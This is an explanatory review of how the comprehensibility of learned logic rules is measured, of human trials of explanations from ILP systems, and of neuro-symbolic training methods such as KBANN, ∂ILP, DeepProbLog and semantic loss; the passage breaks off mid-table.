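| Count | `mother` and `father` only | With `p1` |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4 | 3 |
| Atoms | 12 | 7 |
| Textual size | 36 | 21 |
| Distinct predicates | 3 | 4 |

The program with `p1` is smaller on three of the four counts, but the reader has one more predicate to learn. The four counts stay the same if `p1` is renamed `parent`, which would help a reader, or `ancestor`, which would mislead one.

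### When the shorter program is harder to apply

Size also says little about how much work a program takes to use. Here are two definitions of the even numbers from zero upwards:

```
even(0).
even(N) :- subtract_two(N,M), even(M).
```

```
even(N) :- last_digit(N,0).
even(N) :- last_digit(N,2).
even(N) :- last_digit(N,4).
even(N) :- last_digit(N,6).
even(N) :- last_digit(N,8).
```

The upper program has four atoms and the lower one has ten. To show that 3,718 is even, you have to subtract two 1,859 times with the upper program, but only look at the last digit with the lower one. Most readers would recognise the upper program and use what they already know about even numbers to check the last digit instead. With an unfamiliar relation, they would have to go through the steps.

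Ai and colleagues propose a measure of this work, which they call cognitive cost. A variable costs 1, a constant costs 1 per character, and an atom costs 1 plus the cost of everything in its brackets. The cost of answering a question is the sum over everything that the program evaluates on the way. A Noughts and Crosses board costs 10, for the board predicate and nine squares. Finding one legal move costs 34:

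- 12 for the question (`move`, the board and a variable for the new board)
- 21 for the answer (`move` and two boards)
- 1 for the result "true"

By this measure, MIPlain's five rules for winning at depth 3 take less effort to apply than MIGO's two. But Ai and colleagues don't count the work done inside a primitive. Checking that X has two pairs scores 13, about the same as reading the board, although a person has to look along eight lines to do it. The measure therefore favors programs whose primitives take a lot of work.

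### Asking people which rule they prefer

Another approach is to ask people to judge the rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning algorithms to produce 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. In all, 258 crowdworkers made 1,002 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible, meaning reasonable or likely to be true.

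| Topic | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) |

People preferred longer rules on two topics, cities and mushrooms, and shorter rules on none. Some of them may have misread "and" as "or", since a party for "friends and colleagues" also includes people who are only one or the other. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment on both topics with extra quiz questions about the meaning of "and". The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms (τ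 = 0.28).

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect these preferences to a well-known error. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about a woman who had been a politically active student, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But preferring a longer rule isn't necessarily the same mistake, because an extra condition narrows the cases to which the rule applies, and the prediction may well be more reliable in those cases.

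A further experiment gives a better reason to distrust such judgments. When Fürnkranz and colleagues printed each film rule's prediction record next to it, people favored rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions, but the number of films the percentage was based on made no significant difference. In one pair, the shorter rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer one for 29 of 55 (53%). The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the shorter rule and 13 for the longer one, so the one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

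Preferences also depend on what people already know. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in which 100 students compared decision trees and rule sets. The students found larger models easier to understand for employment contracts, a topic the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller models easier to understand for contact lenses. In an older study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

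A low rating can mean that people didn't understand a rule or that they understood it and disagreed. The neurologists who objected to the dementia rules, for example, had no trouble understanding them. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) separate the two cases in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. They call a model "explainable" if an expert understands it and knows how to apply it to new cases, and "explained" only if the expert also accepts it in the light of the data and existing knowledge.

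Ratings from language models can cost less than ratings from people, but they may not match people's preferences, as the disagreement over the predicate name `divide` showed.

### Asking people to apply a rule

Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility C(S,P) of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. The new cases must be a random sample from the program's domain. If 20 people answer ten questions each and get 164 of the 200 right, C(S,P) is 0.82. Muggleton and colleagues also define inspection time as the average time people spend studying the program before they use it.

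People can score highly on a comprehension test even when the rule is implausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply perfectly despite having no reason to believe it. The score also depends on the type of question, because people who guess get half of yes-or-no questions right on average.

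A comprehension test partly measures memory if participants can't see the program while answering. Schmid and colleagues, who tested students on family relations, showed the program again with the first question. Showing the program is closer to how people check software, since an auditor can keep the rules open.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule set make it hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand and made them about the food and medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A typical line recommended dairy or vegetables if it was "rainy and grumpy or calm". Participants had three kinds of task:

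- **Simulation:** choose something that the rules would recommend for a given alien.
- **Verification:** decide whether a suggested recommendation agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation is right.

Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of items that each line recommended (2 or 5), and how often the same conditions recurred. They also added one, three or five new concepts, which were combinations of conditions used more than once. Some versions gave each concept a name and a definition, and others wrote out its conditions wherever it occurred. The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to reach a correct answer:

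| Change to the rules | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more recommended item per line | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +13.0 s | +7.9 s |

Only adding and naming concepts had significant effects for both medicine and food. Lines and recommended items each had a significant effect for one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either.

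Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. The design also limited how much names could help, because the rules used each named concept only twice and people needed every concept to find the answer. A name that recurs twenty times, or one that the reader already knows, could have a different effect.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably slowed down when the rules were difficult. They also excluded anyone who did badly on the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules.

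People got significantly fewer counterfactual questions right than simulation questions, and in the experiment on length they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. This matters for checking a rule, which often involves asking whether the answer would change if one fact were different.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting a credit-scoring model. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and answered more accurately with them. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that people in the same study answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They add that the participants may simply have lacked knowledge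 of the subject.

Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec. Participants described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from an ordered list, where readers can't safely interpret a rule on its own.

### Comparing explanation with self-study

People may do well with a learned rule only because the task is easy. Michie's ultra-strong criterion deals with this by requiring that people who have learned the system's hypothesis perform better than people who studied only the data. A score of 90% with the learned rule isn't enough if people who study only the examples reach 95%. His two lower criteria need no test on people. The weak one requires only that the system's predictions improve with more data, as a neural network's usually do. The strong one also requires the system to express its hypotheses symbolically,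 as ILP systems do.

Ai and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the explanatory effect:

explanatory effect = accuracy after explanation − accuracy after self-study

The first term on the right is people's average accuracy on new cases after studying an explanation based on the learned program, and the second is their average accuracy after studying only the examples. In the case above, the effect is −5 percentage points, so Ai and colleagues would call the explanation harmful.

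In the experiments, the people who received explanations also saw examples with the correct answers. An explanation can still have a negative effect, because reading it takes attention away from the examples and a reader may remember only part of it. MIPlain's depth-3 strategy is to make exactly one pair in a position where, once the opponent has blocked it, X can make two pairs at once. A player who remembers only "make one pair" can follow that rule and still make many bad moves. Someone who had worked only from the examples might have found a less complete but safer strategy.

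Ai and colleagues conjecture that two conditions limit the benefit of an explanation:

- The effect is negative if the learned program comes from a hypothesis space larger than the group can handle. They put this limit at mⁿp⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ, the earlier count of Metagol's programs, where n is now the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can understand.
- The effect is zero or negative if applying the learned program has at least the cognitive cost of solving the problem with only the most basic primitives.

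With two predicates and four metarules of at most two conditions each, every additional rule the group can understand multiplies the limit by 32. Researchers can't calculate n, the number of rules the group can understand, from the program, so they have to estimate it by testing people.

The explanatory effect also depends on how well people do without an explanation and how the learned program is presented to them. If people score 95% on their own, an explanation can add at most 5 points. The participants in these experiments didn't read Prolog. Ai and colleagues translated the rules into English, adjusted the wording by hand and added pictures of the board. The quality of the translation could make a good program look harmful, or make a program look helpful even though few people would understand it in its original form.

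### Finding mistakes in a rule

Someone who inspects a rule needs to notice where it is wrong, but testing whether people can apply the rule doesn't measure this. For example, a participant who applies the rule that treats a mother's husband as the father gets credit for answering that Louis is Richard's father, whether or not they realise that the rule is wrong about stepfathers.

A more direct test would give people a rule and the concept it should define, and ask for a case where the two differ. For the depth-3 strategy in Noughts and Crosses, a good answer would be a board on which following the rule loses the game. Researchers could measure how many people find such a case, how long they take, and how often they object to a correct rule. The last measure is needed because someone who objects to every rule would also catch every faulty one.

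### Whose comprehension

A program has no single comprehensibility score, because C(S,P) depends on the group of people S. A predicate such as LUMO, for example, is familiar to chemists but not to most other people. Kovalerchuk and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which data scientists explain a medical model in terms of distances, weights and hidden layers, which mean nothing to a doctor.

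Whether a test detects such differences depends on how it presents the new cases. Suppose a rule applies to compounds with a LUMO of at most −1.145, and the test prints the LUMO of every compound. People who have never studied chemistry can compare two numbers as well as chemists can, so both groups may get every question right. If the test instead asks whether −1.145 is a sensible threshold, only the chemists have much chance of answering correctly.

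## What human trials of learned rules found

Four main trials, all by one group of researchers, have tested whether rules learned by ILP systems help people. Stephen Muggleton and Ute Schmid worked on all four, and Lun Ai is the first author of the last three. Each trial compares people who study an explanation of a learned rule with people who learn without one. The results include a large benefit, a smaller benefit and some harm. The largest and most recent trial found no significant difference.

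### A family tree disguised as chemistry

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with first demonstrating ultra-strong machine learning, Michie's highest standard, in a trial published in 2018.

The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück who could read Prolog but knew nothing about ILP. The researchers disguised the grandparent task as fictitious chemistry. The facts had the same structure as a family tree, but "exothermic" replaced "grandparent". Metagol learned four rules from the examples, matching the four grandparent rules about mothers and fathers.

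The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. In one group, 22 students saw the examples, tried to state the rule and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, then saw the rules and answered only the second set of questions.

Only 13 of the 22 students attempted to state the rule, and one succeeded. This student had full marks on both tests, and the researchers left the student out of the averages:

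| Group | Average before seeing the rules | Average after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 of 7 | 5.24 of 7 |
| Saw the rules immediately (21 students) | no test | 4.33 of 7 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but some of it could come from practice, since these students had already answered one set of questions. Comparing 1.76 with the other group's 4.33 avoids this problem. Putting the excluded student back raises the average without the rules to 2.00, so the rules add 2.33 correct answers out of seven, or 33 percentage points. This difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

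The students' starting score was lower than guessing would have given them. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so students who guessed those five would average 2.5 correct answers. They probably scored lower because many skipped questions or answered "don't know", so some of the improvement may come from students who became more willing to answer.

A teacher who knew the answer could have written the same four rules as the machine, and they would have helped the students just as much. The students already knew the concept under another name, so a hint that "exothermic" works like "grandparent" might have helped them as much as the rules did, but no group received one.

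### Explaining moves in the Island Game

Ai and colleagues studied game strategy, starting with three trials using Noughts and Crosses. They tested undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and crowdworkers, and found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

The researchers disguised Noughts and Crosses as the Island Game to make it unfamiliar. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or all three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to the rows of a Noughts and Crosses board and the resources to its columns and diagonals, but players can't see the resources as lines.

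Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is. They then answered 15 test questions, five each on positions they could win in one, two or three moves. In training, they chose between two moves in nine positions and learned which was right. One group also saw text and pictures explaining the moves, based on MIPlain's program, which describes good moves by counting pairs. Finally, everyone answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 questions.

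Of 90 crowdworkers, Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose first scores were within one standard deviation of the average, 29 in each group:

| Position | Result |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant difference between the groups |
| Win in two moves | People with explanations did better than people without (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | People with explanations did worse than before training (p = 0.005) |

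Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations of three-move wins were harmful compared with self-study. But as they word the result, the p-value is for a fall in one group's own score, whereas the explanatory effect compares the two groups after training. The benefit for two-move wins is no longer significant after a common correction for testing three kinds of position, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017.

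Leaving out the highest and lowest scorers doesn't in itself favor either group, because the scores come from before training, but it limits the conclusions to people with average starting scores. The choice of cut-off could also affect the results if the researchers made it after seeing the data. After the same selection, a second sample of students at the University of Bamberg had seven students with explanations and two without, which is too few to settle the matter.

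Some participants also had to explain their moves in writing. For two-move wins, 9 of 23 answers from Bamberg students who had read an explanation of the strategy described it well, compared with 1 of 9 from those who had not. Among the crowdworkers, the figures were 2 of 37 and 1 of 33. Nobody in either sample described the strategy for three-move wins well.

### Learning to merge before learning to sort

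Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, asked whether the order of lessons matters as well as the explanations. Participants arranged fruit by weight. They couldn't see the weights, but they could compare two fruits at a time on a balance. One task was to merge two rows that were already in order, and the other was to sort six to ten fruits from scratch. Merging is a useful step towards sorting because the merge sort algorithm repeatedly combines short ordered rows into longer ones.

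Half the participants learned merging first, and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging, which the researchers based on rules learned by a version of Metagol. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting, and everyone took the sorting test last. The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers and analysed data from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average.

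Scores ran from 0 to 1 and measured how closely an answer matched the correct order. An answer that ordered six fruits correctly except for placing the heaviest third scored 0.66. People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, and they didn't change the effect of which task people learned first.

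The order may have mattered simply because one group had more time to forget the sorting practice. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the sorting test, while the others did the merging tasks in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely eliminate such effects.

They also looked for changes in strategy, by matching the pairs of fruit that people compared against 24 versions of known sorting algorithms. Insertion sort adds one item at a time to an ordered row, and dictionary sort does the same but finds each place by repeatedly halving the row. The table shows the algorithm that increased most in each group:

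| Group | Algorithm | People who used it at least once (practice → test) | Share of answers (practice → test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quicksort | 7 → 13 of 20 | 17.5% → 23.8% |
| Merging first, without explanations | Merge sort | 2 → 9 of 20 | 2.5% → 10.0% |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 → 10 of 20 | 5.0% → 13.8% |
| Sorting first, without explanations | Insertion sort | 7 → 18 of 19 | 18.4% → 24.3% |

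The increase in the number of people who used each algorithm was statistically significant for all but dictionary sort. But the practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use each algorithm in the test. Someone who used quicksort on a random 17.5% of questions would have a 54% chance of using it at least once in four questions and a 79% chance in eight. The share of answers that used each algorithm doesn't have this problem, and it rose by only about six percentage points for quicksort and insertion sort. Ai and colleagues also analysed other algorithms in each group and reported the clearest results, which makes chance findings more likely.

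The group that learned merging first and had explanations scored an average of 0.83 on answers where it used quicksort and 0.73 on the rest (p = 0.043). Abler people may have been more likely to choose quicksort, so this doesn't show that the explanations led people to a better method. In a later paper, the researchers write that explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, but in this trial the significant shift to merge sort came in a group that had no explanations.

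### Explanations written by language models

Researchers had to prepare the explanations in the game and sorting trials by hand. In a trial posted in 2025, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether language models could write them instead.

The participants had to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. They could supply power at one point and see whether the bulb came on, which divides the gates into suspects and gates that must be working. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. If a fraction p of the possible faults is in the smaller group, the expected information from the test is

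H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A test that splits eight possible faults four and four provides 1 bit of information. A two-six split provides 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split provides 0.54. Participants' choices were scored on this measure, with the best available test scoring 1.

An ILP system called Hopper learned this strategy as five programs, each from a single circuit and building on the earlier ones. Two language models trained on computer code described the programs in English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three models then rated these explanations above the handwritten ones from the game and sorting trials. The researchers checked the top-rated quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

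The researchers analysed results from 144 people, of whom 62 read the model-written explanations, 42 read short explanations by experts and 40 learned without either. The test covered circuits, a similar problem about blocked water pipes, and searching for a number in an ordered list. The main analysis, which they had registered in advance, showed no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

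The researchers then looked for differences within subgroups, which they had not planned to do. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than both those without explanations (p = 0.046) and those with model-written ones (p = 0.038). The model-written explanations gave no advantage over self-study (p = 0.75).

For the other two problems, the researchers divided people further by reading time. On the list problem, expert explanations helped strong starters who read slowly, but on the pipe problem, where the analysis covered only difficult questions, the explanations helped strong starters who read quickly. Nobody had predicted these opposite patterns, and they could easily be chance.

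The division into strong and weak starters is also doubtful. The researchers' description suggests that the first question belonged to the final test. If so, people had already read the explanations, which could have affected who counted as a strong starter.

Muggleton and colleagues think the model-written text was too complex for the task. The expert explanation of how to choose a test has 38 words, while the model-written one has over 300 and introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator".

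Another possible reason is that one of the model-written explanations appears to be wrong. It treats every gate as possibly faulty except those that get power only from the test point. Suppose a bulb needs current from two gates on separate cables, and exactly one gate is faulty. If the bulb comes on when you supply power just after gate 1, gate 2 must be working and gate 1 must be faulty. The model-written explanation still treats both as possibly faulty, but the expert explanation separates them correctly. Muggleton and colleagues selected the model-written text because they believed it described the learned strategy correctly.

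The model judges also missed errors. Another explanation, which the participants never saw, proposed a method that fails on many circuits, yet the three judges rated the explanation 6, 8 and 9.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain their mixed results with the two limits introduced in the discussion of comprehensibility. One limit is on the size of the hypothesis space, and the other is on the mental effort of applying the program compared with solving the problem without it. They call the range within these limits a cognitive window. The idea goes back to Michie's "human window", which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as a limit on comprehension set by how much the brain can compute and store.

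The cost of solving the problem without the explanation here means the cost of running another program, learned from the smallest set of primitives that is enough for the task. In Noughts and Crosses, that is MIGO's program, which works by looking ahead. Nobody measured how much effort the game takes people who have no explanation.

In the sorting paper, Ai and colleagues also limit how many steps count towards a program's cognitive cost, to represent limited working memory. In their example of merging two single numbers, the first four entries add up to 15 + 15 + 29 + 1 = 60, but the program has not yet compared the numbers at that point.

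The window only states when explanations will fail. A program that satisfies both conditions may help or may not. The table compares these conditions with the first three trials:

| Explained rules | What the window implies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | No benefit, because both programs cost the same | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | A benefit is possible | Better scores than self-study |
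| Win in three moves | Harm, because the program has too many rules | Worse scores than before training |
| Merging | No benefit, because the program already uses the smallest set of primitives | No significant difference |
| Fictitious chemistry | No benefit, for the same reason as merging | Much better scores |

Ai and colleagues don't apply the window to the chemistry trial, but their reasoning about merging also applies there. Metagol's four rules use only the two basic relations, and every correct program needs both. Applying the rules therefore takes exactly as much effort as applying the basic solution, so the explanation should not have helped, but this trial showed the largest benefit of the four.

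The cost condition seems to assume that people can already carry out the basic solution. That is reasonable for spotting an immediate win or merging two ordered rows. But in the chemistry trial, almost nobody could find the rule, so without reading it they could only guess. The condition therefore applies, at best, to tasks that people already know how to do.

Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on the hypothesis space from participants' written answers about three-move wins, which suggested that the crowdworkers could handle two rules and the students four. By the formula for counting Metagol's programs, the limits are 32² = 1,024 and 32⁴ = 1,048,576 programs. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion programs. But the written answers came from the same experiment whose result the limit was supposed to explain, so the result is not an independent test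 of the limit.

The number of templates and primitives was also the same for every position, so the hypothesis space in this experiment was larger only because the program was longer. The simpler idea that people can't remember seven rules explains the results equally well. The participants also didn't need to search a space of 34 billion programs, since the explanation gave them the answer.

### The same primitives for everyone

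Researchers would have to vary the primitives to find out whether the hypothesis space matters apart from program length. None of the four trials compares explanations of rules learned from different background knowledge. In the chemistry trial, all the students worked with the same two relations. In the circuit trial, both kinds of explanation described the same learned strategy. In the Island Game, even the people without explanations learned what a pair is, so comparing the groups can't show whether knowing this helped.

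The sorting trial comes closest to testing the effect of background knowledge, because people who already know how to merge can use merging as a building block when they learn to sort. Ai and colleagues compare the sorting programs that Metagol learns with and without merging. With merging available, the program needs three rules and draws on eight predicates, rather than five rules and six predicates. By their measure, adding merging reduces the space of possible programs from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 8³ = 512. But every participant had learned merging by the final test, and none saw either sorting program. The trial varied when people learned a concept but did not vary the background knowledge given to the ILP system.

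A direct test could use existing programs from MIGO and MIPlain, which learn to win the same game from different primitives. Researchers could explain MIGO's program to one group and MIPlain's to another. Two more groups would study only examples, one of them after learning what a pair is. This would separate the benefit of a rule that mentions pairs from the benefit of knowing what a pair is.

Other experiments cover parts of this question. The dementia study varied the constraints but measured only acceptance. The study of family relations varied the predicates that students saw, and Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude from it that intermediate concepts help only if they mean something to the reader.

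The published discussion of these trials also mentions no independent replications. In the circuit paper, Muggleton and colleagues cite only their own group's chemistry, game and sorting trials as earlier demonstrations of ultra-strong learning. The closest to a repeated experiment is the series of three Noughts and Crosses trials, in which explanations based on MIPlain's program had no consistent effect.

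## Training neural networks against logical rules

The human trials all used rules from systems that search for logic programs directly. Neural networks learn numerical weights, but researchers have used logical rules to train them since the early 1990s. Some methods turn a domain theory into the network's initial weights. Others learn weights for candidate rules, or train a network to recognise concepts and use fixed rules to derive the answer from them.

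### Turning a domain theory into a network

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. KBANN, a system from 1990, uses this to translate rules into units. One of its domain theories contains this rule about DNA:

`contact :- minus35, minus10.`

KBANN creates a unit for `contact` and connects it to the units for the two conditions. If both connections have a weight of 4 and the threshold is 6, `contact` becomes active only when both conditions hold. A negated condition gets a negative weight. KBANN also adds connections with very small weights between units that the theory does not link, in case the theory is incomplete. Training on examples then adjusts all the weights.

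The theory describes promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Its 14 rules require exact matches at particular positions, which real promoters rarely have. The rules matched none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences.

After training, the revised theory exists only as weights. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two ways of turning it back into rules. SUBSET looks for sets of connections that are enough to activate a unit and writes each set as a rule. MofN groups connections with similar weights and treats them as interchangeable. Suppose a unit has three connections of weight 6.1, four of weight 1.1 and a threshold of 11. Two of the heavy connections are enough to activate it, while one heavy connection and all four light ones add up to only 10.5. MofN therefore drops the light connections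 and writes "if 2 of these 3 conditions hold".

Towell and Shavlik also tested both methods on splice junctions, the points where cells cut superfluous pieces out of a gene's copy:

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original theory | 50% | 61% |
| Rules extracted by SUBSET | 322 | 364 |
| SUBSET's agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
| MofN's agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |

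The agreement figures are for training examples. MofN's rule sets were far smaller than SUBSET's. The MofN set that Towell and Shavlik print for promoters has nine rules and drops the original theory's conditions about the twist of the DNA. One rule requires only three matches out of five. Others are harder to use, such as one that multiplies the number of matches with each of three patterns by a weight (3.8, 3.0 and −3.0) and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but much easier to understand than the network's 3,000 connections, though they did not test this on readers.

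On the promoter task, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on new cases than three learners that work directly on rules or decision trees. They were not significantly less accurate than the network. On the splice-junction task, which only two of the three learners could handle, those two, MofN and the network did about equally well.

The extracted rules were a poor guide to the network's mistakes. On splice junctions, MofN's rules matched the network's answer in 95% of the cases the network got right, but in only 31% of those it got wrong. Someone reading the rules to find the network's errors would miss many of them. Since the rules were about as accurate as the network, a user could avoid the problem by running the rules instead.

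MofN labels its rules with the names from the original theory, on the assumption that training hasn't changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually quite stable. A biologist can also check the meaning of `minus10`, because the extracted rules define it by particular nucleotides at numbered positions.

A network given a faulty theory can learn less well than one given no theory. In a test on an artificial problem, Towell and Shavlik altered the correct theory in 15 ways. With seven of the altered theories, the network could not learn its training examples. A network that started with random weights learned the same problem reliably from 47% of the possible cases.

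### Learning weights over candidate rules

∂ILP, which learned what a father is from two examples, uses templates to generate candidate rules and gives each candidate a weight. In a simplified case, suppose there are only two candidates:

```
father(X,Y) :- husband(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
father(X,Y) :- brother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

The system converts the weights into shares that add up to 1. If both shares are 0.5, the system gives a probability of 0.5 that Louis VII is the father of Philip II, because only the first rule applies to them. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is −ln p for a positive example with predicted probability p, and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. This example is positive, so its loss is 0.69. Shifting the shares to 0.95 and 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.05.

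Training can make this shift gradually because a small change in a weight causes a small change in the loss. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021) describes the process as a continuous form of induction. This process also makes the learner tolerant of mistakes in the data. If one of 20 positive examples wrongly gives a child's uncle as the father, the total loss is lowest when the correct rule has a share of 0.95 and the wrong rule has 0.05. The system still uses the wrong rule a little, so the correct rule alone doesn't describe the system faithfully.

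*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* says that traditional inductive logic programming systems, unlike its own, cannot cope with mislabelled examples. This overstates the difference, since Aleph, a traditional system, also accepts rules that get some examples wrong.

*Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neural Logic Machines avoid ∂ILP's heavy memory use when there are many objects, but that people can't extract the rules they learn. A later design replaces some of the neural layers with approximate logical operators, which makes it easier to interpret but slower to run. *ANDRE* uses no rule templates and reports that its learner still recovers correct rules when a moderate share of the labels is wrong.

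### Networks that supply the facts

∂ILP starts from facts about named people. A photograph contains no such facts, so another family of systems uses a neural network to produce them. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) introduced a language whose programs can contain neural predicates. A network supplies the probability that a neural predicate is true, and ordinary rules draw conclusions from these predicates and their probabilities.

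Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a self-driving car as an example. We can write its rules as:

```
stop(Image) :- red_light(Image).
stop(Image) :- pedestrian(Image).
```

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. The car should go only if neither is present, so the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. In general, the system adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts c that the rules K allow together with the answer y:

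P(y | image) = Σ P(c | image), over every c consistent with y under K

This form applies to rules that give exactly one answer for each combination. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so DeepProbLog converts the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that is often much smaller than the full sum. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) explains that the system trains the network through this circuit by calculating how each of the network's outputs affects the answer.

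The training data usually contain only the final answers, such as "stop" or "go", because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Training on these answers alone can reinforce a network's mistakes. Suppose the image above shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The label "stop" is correct, so training raises its probability. A small increase in the probability of a red light raises the probability of "stop" eight times as much as an equal increase for a pedestrian (0.8 against 0.1). Training therefore mainly raises the probability of a red light, which is the wrong concept.

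### Semantic loss

Rules can also act as a penalty during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a loss that depends on how probable it is that a network's outputs satisfy a constraint α. If pᵢ is the probability that output i is true, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor:

L(α, p) = −ln Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

The sum covers every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies α. For each combination, the first product covers the true outputs and the second covers the false ones.

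Take a traffic light that always shows exactly one colour, and a network that gives probabilities of 0.8 for red, 0.3 for amber and 0.1 for green. Three combinations satisfy the constraint:

| Colour showing | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only red | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Only amber | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Only green | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The probabilities of the three outcomes with exactly one colour add up to 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572 = 0.56. If training changes the outputs to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02, the loss falls to 0.12. It falls by the same amount if the light is actually green, because the constraint requires one colour without specifying which.

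Developers multiply the semantic loss by a number that sets its importance, then add it to the network's ordinary loss. After training, the network produces answers without using the rules, so it can still break them on new images. DeepProbLog applies its rules to every answer. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) points out that DeepProbLog also works with rules that contain variables for objects and relations, whereas semantic loss works only with fixed true-or-false statements.

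### Correct answers from the wrong concepts

These systems can follow a correct rule and still get its concepts wrong. Suppose a network reads two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The developers supply this rule and the correct label for every pair of images, but they don't label which bit each image shows.

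If the same network reads both images, it can assign values to the two bits in four ways:

| How the network reads a bit | Labels for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Fits? |
|---|---|---|
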